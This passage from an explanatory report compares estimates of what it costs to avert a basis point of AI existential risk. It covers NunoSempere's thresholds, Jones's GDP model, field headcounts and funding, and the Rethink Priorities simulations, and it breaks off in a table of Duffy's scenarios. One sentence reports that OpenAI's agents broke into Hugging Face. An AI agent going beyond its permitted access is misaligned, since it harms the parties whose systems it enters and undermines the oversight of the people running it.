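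He based the lenient threshold on the cost of the largest conceivable effort. He first considered an asteroid heading straight for Earth, which humanity might spend ten years of its entire output, about $1,000 trillion, to deflect. He doubts that people could cooperate so closely against a less obvious threat such as misaligned AI. So he imagined a "mega Manhattan project" employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lowering the risk from 100% to zero. A typical combination of these inputs costs about $32 trillion. Dividing that by the 10,000 basis points of risk removed gives about $3 billion per basis point, with a spread of $400 million to $23 billion.

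The $5.4 million headline figure is a mean, while the $3 billion one is close to the median of the second model, whose mean is $6.6 billion. The 100% baseline risk in the second calculation matters more than this difference. If the risk is 10%, which is within the range NunoSempere used for the first threshold, a $32 trillion project can avert at most 1,000 basis points, at about $32 billion each. Cotra's $20 billion per basis point would fail the threshold NunoSempere states but pass the one with a 10% baseline.

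NunoSempere also acknowledges that a limit on what civilisation would pay doesn't logically bind a small group of donors, who may coordinate better and care more about the distant future. He keeps the threshold because a project that costs more than this could not solve the problem even if all of humanity paid for it, which he calls "a loud warning sign of gross inefficiency". That warning is reasonable for a whole approach to AI safety but weaker for a single late project, because the last basis points of any risk probably cost far more than the average basis point.

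The higher price threshold is more than 500 times the lower one. Most of the answers that grantmakers and researchers gave Zhang fall between the two, so the thresholds rarely determine whether to make a grant.

### Counting future people

The $3.5 billion break-even price is based only on people now alive. SoGive tried to estimate how the price changes when other beings are included. By its estimate, an extinction this century could destroy between 8 billion and 5 × 10⁵⁵ morally valuable beings. For the upper figure, SoGive assumed a very long future across a large region of space. Averting one basis point of this risk would save between 800,000 and 5 × 10⁵¹ beings in expectation, which is worth between £4 billion and £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ at SoGive's standard of £5,000 per life.

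SoGive put all the money in the world at £10 trillion to £100 trillion. The value of a basis point reaches £50 trillion with only 10¹⁴ beings at stake, which is near the bottom of the range. Beyond that, nobody could pay the amount, so it can't serve as a price. The valuation also has no natural upper limit. SoGive's readers disagreed about whether to assume humanity would last a million years, like a typical mammal species, the 5 billion years left to the Sun, or the roughly 100 trillion years in which stars will shine. Each step multiplies the value of a basis point by thousands. Other readers thought the range was too high for some catastrophes, because most animals would survive if only humans died out, and less would be lost if alien civilisations would fill the same space.

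The philosopher David Thorstad objects that such calculations neglect cumulative risk. Humanity can have an enormous future only if it survives every later century as well as this one. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a critical reply to his work, illustrates his point with a billion-year future. Even if the risk of extinction were only 0.001% in each thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would be about 0.0045%. Averting a basis point of risk this century therefore adds much less than a basis point to the chance of reaching that future.

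SoGive applied the argument to a future of at most 800,000 years, starting from Ord's estimate that the existential risk this century is one in six. If the risk stays that high, humanity has practically no chance of lasting the full period. Raising that chance to one basis point would require cutting the risk in every century from one in six to about 0.11%, a reduction of 1,656 basis points.

In a simple model, the value of averting risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later ones. If humanity survives this century and then faces the same risk *r* in every later one, it lasts 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. Averting one basis point of risk now therefore adds 0.0001/*r* centuries in expectation. The table assumes 10 billion lives per century and values each at $5,000.

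| Risk in each later century | Average centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives saved by one basis point now | Value of the basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 6 million | $30 billion |
| 1% | 100 | 100 million | $500 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 billion | $5 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 trillion | $5,000 trillion |

If risk stays at one in six, a basis point of risk reduction is worth only about eight times as much when all future people are counted as when only those now alive are. Its value is astronomical only if the risk falls very low and stays there.

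Defenders of longtermism reply that this may well happen. They think humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is unusually high, and will be much safer afterwards, for instance because it has spread beyond Earth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) describes an economic version of this argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be advanced enough to face high risk but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. If so, faster growth could reduce the total danger by shortening this period.

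The reply works only if the later risk becomes extremely small, since a fall from one in six to 1% per century still leaves an average future of 100 centuries. Its defenders can answer that they don't need to be confident the risk will fall that far. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the last row of the table should value a basis point at $50 trillion or more, whatever it is worth in the other 99% of cases. Most of that value comes from a scenario this person thinks is unlikely.

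Thorstad's objection bears mainly on the choice between funding work on existential risk and giving to global health. A donor who has already set money aside for reducing existential risk this century should still buy the cheapest basis points of risk reduction, because risk in later centuries changes the value of every basis point in the same proportion.

### What governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that a policy based on the value of future generations would "overshoot" by making governments impose extreme costs on present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. They therefore use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. This method values lives by what citizens will pay to lower their own risk of death.

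Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points) in that decade. Because fewer than 9 billion people are alive, each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of that amount, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With their preferred inputs, which include a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

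Under these assumptions, each basis point of catastrophe risk averted costs $40 billion with the smaller reduction and $8 billion with the larger one. Averting a basis point of existential risk would cost more, because many such catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild. If each catastrophe kills 5 billion people, the measures save a life somewhere in the world for $80,000 or $16,000. Either is a good price for a government that values its citizens' lives at $7 million each, but a donor who wants only to save present lives could save more of them through global health charities, which save a life for $5,000.

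Shulman and Thornley do little to establish how well the measures work. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar" and say a full defence would take more space than they have. To achieve their preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points, the measures would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk, which Shulman and Thornley put at about 1.85% over the decade.

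Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, mostly for protection against pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They don't estimate how much of the risk reduction would come from the AI work. If the full $10 billion were spent, the cost per basis point would be $10 billion if the work averted one basis point of risk and $2 billion if it averted five.

The pandemic measures have better support. A pandemic as damaging as COVID-19 has struck about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%, and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. If the measures cut the annual risk by a fifth, they are worth $32 billion a year, more than they cost, even if no worse pandemic ever comes. The reduction of a fifth is still an assumption, but the frequency and damage are based on experience, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

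Shulman and Thornley also warn advocates against combining a benefit estimate that counts future generations with a government's ordinary threshold for spending, because this could justify more spending than most citizens would accept.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers AI alone and asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. He cites the response to COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if officials value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual GDP per person.

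In his model, existential risk falls as spending rises, with diminishing returns:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here *x* is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points.

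With these inputs, and no weight on future generations, Jones found that the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowered the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain input from a range. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65.1% of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. In 33.1% of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. When he gave modest weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the share of runs in which at least 1% was justified rose to 84.2%. Jones keeps his main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, in the abstract of the published chapter.

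One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones said he could not name the right number exactly, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The next table converts each analysis's assumed effectiveness into a cost per basis point, taking annual US GDP as $31 trillion.

| Assumption | Spending | Reduction in risk | Cost per basis point |
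|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred estimate | $400 billion | 50 basis points | $8 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | $400 billion | 10 basis points | $40 billion |
| Jones, more effective spending | $31 trillion | 40 basis points | $0.8 trillion |
| Jones, baseline | $31 trillion | 25 basis points | $1.2 trillion |
| Jones, less effective spending | $31 trillion | 10 basis points | $3.1 trillion |

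Jones's baseline cost is about 30 times Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figure, and 12,000 times the $100 million at which Zhang would readily fund a project. Part of the gap reflects scale, since the first few million dollars spent on a neglected problem should achieve more per dollar than the trillionth. But Jones did not base his estimate of effectiveness on any study of safety research. In his simulations, the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP eliminates can be anything from 0 to 99%, with every value equally likely. The ten million draws show how the answer varies with this assumption, but not which value is correct.

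Readers cannot infer a dollar's effectiveness from the recommended level of spending, because that level first rises with effectiveness, as the work becomes worth doing, and then falls, as a smaller sum becomes enough. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend each year is 7.2% of GDP if spending a full year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would remove half, and 12.5% if it would remove four fifths.

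The baseline result in the March 2025 version also seems too high for its own inputs. The United States has about 330 million people, so averting a basis point of extinction risk saves 33,000 American lives, worth $330 billion at $10 million each. Under Jones's assumptions, averting that much risk costs about $1.2 trillion. Even the first dollars, which achieve the most in his model, would return less than half their cost. The result is probably too high because he measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts only one year of spending, when the spending lasts for ten. If so, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and the simulations need recalculating. His simpler argument doesn't have this problem. If $100,000 a person is a fair price for removing a 1% risk, a society could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for two decades, provided the money removed the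 whole risk.

Jones considers 50 basis points of risk removable. If AI safety work could avert all 50 at Zhang's $100 million per basis point, the total cost would be $5 billion, less than 2% of what the United States would spend in one year at 1% of GDP.

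## Estimates from the record of the field

The top-down method divides the total cost of the AI safety community so far by a guess at how much existential risk the community has averted.

Researchers can at least count the people and the money. They can't observe the risk averted, because any catastrophe still lies in the future.

### NunoSempere's model

NunoSempere built the most explicit version for SoGive and gave a range for each of four inputs. The last column gives the geometric midpoint (the square root of the product of the low and high values), which suits ranges that span several orders of magnitude.

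| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk averted by the community | 0.01% (1 basis point) | 2% (200 basis points) | 0.14% (14 basis points) |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 1,732 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | $102,000 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |

Multiplying the last three midpoints gives a total cost of about $813 million. Dividing that by 14.1 basis points gives about $58 million per basis point, or 17 basis points per billion dollars.

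A basis point would cost $315,000 if every input took its most favourable value and $10.5 billion if every input took its least favourable. NunoSempere's own range is narrower, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, because randomly drawn inputs are rarely all extreme in the same direction. His median is $26.7 million, less than half the figure from the midpoints. The shape of the distribution probably explains this difference. He recommends beta distributions for probabilities, and one fitted to a range of 0.01% to 2% has a median of about 0.3%, twice the geometric midpoint.

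Averaging costs instead of returns is especially misleading here. The mean cost in the same model is $94 billion per basis point, because in a few draws the community averts almost no risk. The mean return is 136 basis points per billion dollars, which corresponds to $7.4 million per basis point.

NunoSempere prefers to start from the effect of the whole community because he finds one researcher's effect too small to have intuitions about. To estimate the latter, he would have to multiply the chance that a research agenda is sound by the chance that this person's work on it makes the difference. He uses the model as a benchmark for other proposals. A funder can always pay for more technical research, for example through MATS, which trains new researchers under experienced mentors, so a proposal should avert at least as much risk per dollar as that research to be worth funding.

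Risk averted is the only input that nobody can count, and the range for it is his own judgement. He thought the effect was not completely insignificant but "definitely" below 5%, and settled on 2% as a ceiling. The high end of this range is 200 times the low end, compared with 33 times for the number of people and a little over twice for each of the other two inputs. Most of the uncertainty in the answer therefore comes from the estimate of risk averted.

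Forecasts of the remaining risk offer a rough check on the ceiling. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and 80 domain experts put it at 3%. If 0.38% remains and the field has already averted 2 percentage points, it has removed 84% of the original risk, which is hard to believe of such a small community. With 3% remaining, the share is 40%, and with the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey, it is 17%. The ceiling should therefore be lower for people who think the risk is low.

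### How old the model is, and SoGive's doubts

NunoSempere published the model in July 2026 but described it as "very old work" that SoGive had commissioned a few years before. He probably wrote it around 2023. He based the size of the field on a 2022 count of 100 to 800 full-time workers. He raised the upper limit to 10,000 because interest had grown since then and some research helps with safety without being called safety research.

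SoGive added an editor's note doubting all four inputs. It suspected that the community was smaller and had averted more risk than he assumed, that each person cost more, and that the average career so far was much shorter. SoGive gave no replacement numbers. The higher cost per person would raise the cost of averting a basis point of risk, and the other three corrections would lower it.

### The arithmetic with newer counts

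The fullest recent headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. For each organisation, the author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that every update had also raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be one and a half to two times the current count. Doubling the count for the whole field would give 2,200 people.

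The growth rates in that analysis are also relevant to SoGive's doubt about career length. The technical workforce has grown by 21% a year and the non-technical workforce by about 30%. A field that grows steadily at 21% has accumulated about five years of work per current worker, and one that grows at 30% has accumulated about four. Both figures fit NunoSempere's range of three to seven years. If the field grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, the figure is only about three, but part of that increase is due to the author listing more organisations the second time.

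SoGive was probably right about the cost per person. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, lists gifts totalling about $566 million for 2025. That is $515,000 per person for a headcount of 1,100, or $257,000 for 2,200, well above NunoSempere's maximum of $150,000. Some of the gap is an artefact, since a large grant can cover several years and some money appears twice in the digest when one funder gives through another. Grants also pay for computing power and offices. But AI companies, rather than donors, pay some of the people in the headcount, so the true gap may be wider.

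A donor could base the estimate on total giving instead of headcount. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If giving by all funders had doubled every year up to 2025, the cumulative total would be about twice what they all gave in 2025, or $1.13 billion. The real total is probably higher, because other funders' giving grew more slowly, so a larger share of it came in earlier years.

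| Measure of cost | Total cost | Cost per basis point if the field averted 14 | Cost per basis point if it averted 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's midpoints | $813 million | $58 million | $4.1 million |
| 1,100 people, his other midpoints | $517 million | $37 million | $2.6 million |
| 2,200 people, his other midpoints | $1.03 billion | $73 million | $5.2 million |
| Philanthropic gifts to the end of 2025 | $1.13 billion | $80 million | $5.7 million |

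If the field averted only one basis point of existential risk, the cost per basis point is everything the field has spent. Better data on staff and spending can change the estimate by a factor of about two, while the guess about how much risk the field averted changes it by a factor of 200.

### What the next dollar buys

All of these figures are averages over past spending, and the next dollar probably averts less risk. A reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made this objection to a similar calculation, arguing that 500 people probably have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000 people.

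Spending is growing so quickly that the difference matters. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The expected gifts in Manifund's digest total about $1.85 billion for the year, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Nobody has measured how the risk averted rises with total spending, but suppose it rises with the square root, so that four times the money averts twice the risk. If the first $1.13 billion averted 14 basis points, another $1.85 billion brings the total averted to 23 basis points. The nine basis points added in 2026 then cost about $210 million each, compared with $80 million for each of the first 14, and the next one would cost about $260 million.

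Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The projection assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and pay out a tenth of it each year. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than every funder in Manifund's digest expects to give in 2026. TNW adds that this money would shrink if AI shares fell. An earlier edition of the digest, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), noted in July 2026 that every large funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that new converts had not yet brought much money.

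Coefficient Giving writes that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. When people are scarce, some of each new dollar goes into higher pay for researchers who would have worked on safety anyway. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent. It also argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If it is right, a dollar that helps an organisation grow today makes later donations more effective, and a simple model of diminishing returns understates that dollar's value. NunoSempere accepts that his benchmark changes with the funding available, and that it would need replacing if another billionaire paid for all the plausible technical research.

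### The same division applied to a career

Individuals use the same method to decide whether to join the field. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* offered an interactive tool for estimating the chance that one more researcher averts an existential catastrophe. A more recent attempt, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, gives a deliberately low case and a best guess:

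- In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%. Each saves about one life per year of work.
- In the best guess, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%. Each saves a life for every five minutes of work.

The post's inputs imply a cost per basis point, though the post doesn't state one. At $100,000 per researcher per year, the low case costs $20 billion and averts one basis point. The best guess costs $1.25 billion and averts 250 basis points, or $5 million per basis point. The cost per basis point is 4,000 times as high in the low case as in the best guess, although the post assumes only four times as many researchers.

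Both cases also assume that without the research everyone dies, after 30 years in the low case and after 10 in the best guess. If the baseline risk is instead 10% and the research removes the same fraction of it, each basis point of risk averted costs ten times as much, or $200 billion in the low case and $50 million in the best guess.

In the comments, a reader suspected that much of the research makes products safer without affecting extinction risk. The author estimated that the field had about 2,000 people and said readers could adjust the estimate if they thought only 200 of them did worthwhile work. That adjustment makes each of the 200 ten times as valuable, but a donor benefits only by identifying them. The same is true in the microdoom model, where a tenth of the workers do most of the good.

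### Counting researchers instead of risk

Some evaluators measure what a programme produces rather than guess about risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that measure output in quality-adjusted research years. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one as a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) done today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling AI systems.

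In the models, a professor's hour counts as ten of a scientist's hours, and an engineer's or doctoral student's hour counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Work done a year later counts for 20% less, and the models also account for people leaving the profession. A programme's benefit is the number of research years expected with it minus the number expected without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme teaches ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. That gives 1.16 research years per student and 11.6 in total, before any discounting. The full models produce these results:

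| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
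| Paying a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

One year of a scientist's work counts as 84 research years because the Center assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as the average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. In the Center's parallel models for established researchers, a social event at a major machine-learning conference, with a budget of $5,200, counts as 150 research years, mostly because it reaches many people cheaply and the Center assumes that it shifts their later research very slightly towards safety.

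The inputs come from surveys of people who run such programmes and from the Center's staff, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calls them "first-pass guesses". The modellers didn't discuss the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers, and they counted only technical safety research, although Atlas had broader aims. The university group's rank among the four student programmes also depends on the discount rate, ranging from first at a very high rate to tied for last at a very low one. The models are most useful for identifying which assumption two people disagree about.

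*Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by the consultancy Arb Research, uses a similar measure to evaluate a programme that introduces people to safety research through team projects. To compare its results with the Center's, Arb proposed counting each new researcher as ten quality-adjusted years. At that rate, the Center's university group produces a new researcher for about $70,000, and the stipends produce one for about $29,000.

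Such figures depend on who gets the credit. One person in the discussion of the evaluation went on to two rounds of MATS and then about a year of independent research. If the camp, MATS and whoever paid for the independent research each count this person as their new researcher, one researcher is counted three times. NunoSempere thinks MATS is probably at least as cost-effective as the community on average. He bases this on how it selects and mentors talent, without accounting for what its fellows would have done otherwise.

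Published reviews of past grants are even scarcer. NunoSempere, citing his own unpublished research, thinks the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't have a great record of success. He also thinks its results vary too much from year to year to serve as a benchmark. The fund closed in August 2026, and its last full account of its grants runs to March 2024, according to Manifund.

Even a complete record of the field's work would not show how much risk that work averts. NunoSempere's midpoints imply that 561 ordinary years of work avert one basis point of existential risk. If each of those years equals one quality-adjusted research year, the university group averts a basis point for about $3.9 million, but if each is worth 84, as for the Center's talented scientist, the cost rises to about $330 million. Both figures also depend on NunoSempere's guess about what the community has achieved.

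Work outside research raises the same difficulty. Coefficient Giving gave the research group Redwood Research a $36.6 million grant in November 2025. TNW reports that in 2026 Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Outsiders can confirm that the investigation took place and read its findings. At Zhang's $100 million per basis point, the grant would need to avert 0.37 of a basis point to be worth making, and outsiders cannot tell from the record of the investigation whether it did.

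### Whether the field has raised the risk

NunoSempere's range for risk averted begins at one basis point, so his model excludes the possibility that the community has made things worse, though he raises it himself. By arguing that AI would be powerful, the community may have attracted people who wanted power or profit and cared little about the danger. He notes that the rationality community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking that took up AI risk early, was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their success then drew in imitators such as Mistral and Inflection AI.

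Safety research can also do harm more directly. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that much of it makes AI systems better at doing what people want, which makes them more capable and more likely to be deployed. If safety is very hard, a system that seems safe at deployment may well be unsafe. The danger is greatest if failures come suddenly. If they come gradually, each improvement in safety helps. The post also argues that companies would probably do much of the empirical work anyway, so a donor who funds it changes less, while highly theoretical work might not happen at all without donors.

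NunoSempere considers three replies. A funder can support only work that seems hard to misuse, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He concedes that such work can still signal to others that AI is powerful. A funder can also lower its estimate of the benefit to account for grants that may do harm. Or it can argue that AI already has everyone's attention, so more publicity now changes little, even if publicity did harm in the past.

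The point about attention is convincing for 2026, when governments and investors already know that AI matters. It doesn't cover research that makes systems easier to sell, or safety-minded staff who help a company build them faster. It also weakens the top-down method. If the field's main harm came from publicity that can't be repeated, a calculation that includes that harm is a poor guide to new grants. So is one that leaves out the harm but includes early successes that can't be repeated either.

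Funders disagree about which work does harm. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, set up an advisory panel of nine outside participants for proposals whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. Manifund reports that the fund asked them to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The fund's main round recommended 115 grants that year.

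## Simulation models

NunoSempere's model of the field does not allow for the possibility that spending raises the risk. A simulation can include that possibility, as well as the more likely one that a project achieves nothing. In 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that includes both. Donors can use it to compare AI projects with work in global health and animal welfare, and can replace its inputs with their own.

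### How the cross-cause model handles an AI project

The user sets a range for each uncertain input, and the computer then simulates the project 150,000 times. Each simulation goes through these steps:

1. The computer draws one value for each input, such as the project's cost or the yearly risk of extinction, from the range the user has set.
2. It draws at random whether the project has any effect on the risk.
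3. If the project has an effect, another random draw settles whether it lowers the risk or raises it.
4. The computer changes the yearly risk by a sampled proportion. The change lasts for a few decades, since the team assumes that no project alters the risk forever.
5. It works out whether a catastrophe happens with the project and without it, and counts the difference in years of human life.

In most simulations the last step gives zero. Either no catastrophe was coming in those decades, or one happens despite the project.

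The team could have multiplied the benefit by the chance of success instead of drawing outcomes at random. The average would be the same, but a donor would not see how often the money achieves nothing or does harm.

### The default AI projects

The model came with sample projects, including two on AI misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The larger one costs $8 billion to $20 billion and has a 2.7% chance of affecting existential risk at all. Any effect has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it, so the project has a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. If it raises the risk, the increase is 30% as large as the reduction would have been.

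A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum combined these defaults and calculated that the project would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. If that is an absolute reduction, the project averts 60 basis points, or 3 to 7.5 per billion dollars. Each basis point then costs $133 million to $333 million, roughly the range in which Zhang would fund a project or lean towards funding it. NunoSempere's review gives $1.6 million to $4 million for the same figures. The project would have to avert 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points of risk, to reach those prices, so they look like an arithmetic error.

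The commenter's calculation leaves out the harm from efforts that backfire. If the 0.6% already counts only the 70% of effects that are good, subtracting the expected harm lowers the risk reduction from 60 basis points to about 52. This modestly raises the cost, to between $153 million and $382 million per basis point.

Whether the 0.6% is an absolute reduction matters more. To cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points on average, a project with a 2.7% chance of having any effect must cut it by at least 22 percentage points when it works. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the entire baseline risk below that. Rethink Priorities measures a project's effect as a proportional cut in yearly risk, so the 0.6% may be relative too. With a baseline of 10%, a relative cut of 0.6% is only 6 basis points, and each basis point costs $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion.

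Another user's results also suggest that 60 basis points is too high. A misalignment project costing more than $10 billion had no effect in more than 99.6% of that user's simulations. The project can't have lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of simulations it changed, so it averted fewer than 40 basis points. The price of $133 million to $333 million is therefore best treated as a favourable reading of the defaults.

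The smaller project lowers absolute existential risk by 0.000001 to 0.000055 (0.01 to 0.55 basis points). The commenters who quoted this range did not give the project's cost. To match Zhang's $100 million per basis point, the project could cost at most $1 million at the low end of the range and $55 million at the high end.

### Whether the defaults are too pessimistic

The commenter who objected to these defaults thought $8 billion or more should buy better than a 3% chance of success. The user who reported the 99.6% had expected a project nearly as large as the Manhattan Project to have some effect in more than 10% of possible worlds.

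A member of the team replied that money alone may not solve the problem. The donor's billions change the outcome only if making AI safe is neither so hard that no sum is enough nor so easy that others will manage without them, and even then companies and governments have to adopt the solution. An outsider may also find it harder to hire experts and win support than a government or someone inside the industry. But the team member also thought it plausible that the project should be assigned a higher chance of having some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good, since a few billion dollars would probably change something, for better or worse.

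In a separate discussion, a reader asked why the large project was more likely to fail than the small one. The developers at Rethink Priorities agreed that this looked wrong and expected to update the sample projects. They said users should take all the defaults lightly, because the team had focused on building a general tool and had not tried to agree on its own assumptions.

The team's argument justifies some pessimism about large sums, but it doesn't establish that the chance of an effect is 2.7% in particular. If that chance is 10% and nothing else changes, the favourable price falls from $133–333 million per basis point to $36–90 million. Funders who disagree about this input could reasonably make opposite decisions.

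### Why 150,000 simulations are not enough

With inputs that Rethink Priorities considered plausible, work on existential risk had a much higher long-run expected value than work in other areas. But when the team simulated a very long future, the average of 150,000 simulations was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The average stabilized only after billions of simulations.

For example, suppose a project prevents the loss of an enormous future in one simulation out of 100,000 and causes such a loss in one out of 300,000. It does three times as much good as harm. But a batch of 150,000 simulations contains on average only 1.5 successes and 0.5 backfires. About one batch in eight will contain more backfires than successes, and about one in four will contain equal numbers, often zero of each. With 3 billion simulations, there would be about 30,000 successes and 10,000 backfires, and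 the sign of the project's estimated effect would no longer be in doubt.

The average is harder to estimate in the real model because the successes differ enormously in value. Most of it comes from the few successes in which humanity spreads through the galaxy. The team found that results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could account for a large share of the expected value, even for some less speculative projects.

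One reader asked why the team used random sampling when it could calculate the answer directly. The developers replied that sampling works with almost any model, while exact methods can stop working when someone changes the model's structure. They also planned to let users run billions of simulations. That would remove the sampling error, but the answer would still depend on the ranges people chose.

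The long-run value depends most on the ranges chosen for how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they spread through space. Nobody has good evidence about either. In the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024), a philosopher on the team, reports a colleague's finding that a future in which risk falls after a time of perils and value grows with the cube of time is worth 110 million times as much as one in which risk and value stay constant.

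By default the model stops after 1,000 years, which the developers called a compromise. One critic expected humanity to gain the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives if it got through the time of perils, and thought the defaults undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another commenter replied that if the population stayed at today's level, a future that large would require an existential risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. The developers accepted that they probably underestimated the future and told users who disagreed with the default to extend the period.

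The simulation also draws each input independently, so it leaves out any correlations between them. If projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread quickly through space, for example, the expected value of the work could be hugely negative. The team had no particular reason to expect this correlation, but thought that omitting one like it could reverse the model's rankings.

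### Duffy's twelve projects

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy asked whether reducing existential risk is a good use of money for someone who values only the people alive in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly the lifetimes of Duffy's possible grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren. She assumed that the population and quality of life would stay about the same or improve slightly.

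Duffy invented twelve projects, each costing $100 million, and described each with four inputs: the chance *p* that it has any effect, the chance *g* that an effect is good, the size *h* of a harmful effect relative to a good one, and the reduction *b* in risk if the project succeeds. The expected reduction is approximately:

*p* × [*g* − (1 − *g*)*h*] × *b*

If scenario 7 typically averts 9 basis points per billion dollars when it succeeds, and a backfire is typically 0.3 times as large, the formula gives 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.3) × 9, or about 7 basis points per billion. Duffy's simulations gave 7.2. The table's last column is in years of healthy life and includes the benefit of averting non-existential catastrophes.

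| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per billion if it succeeds | Expected basis points per billion | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
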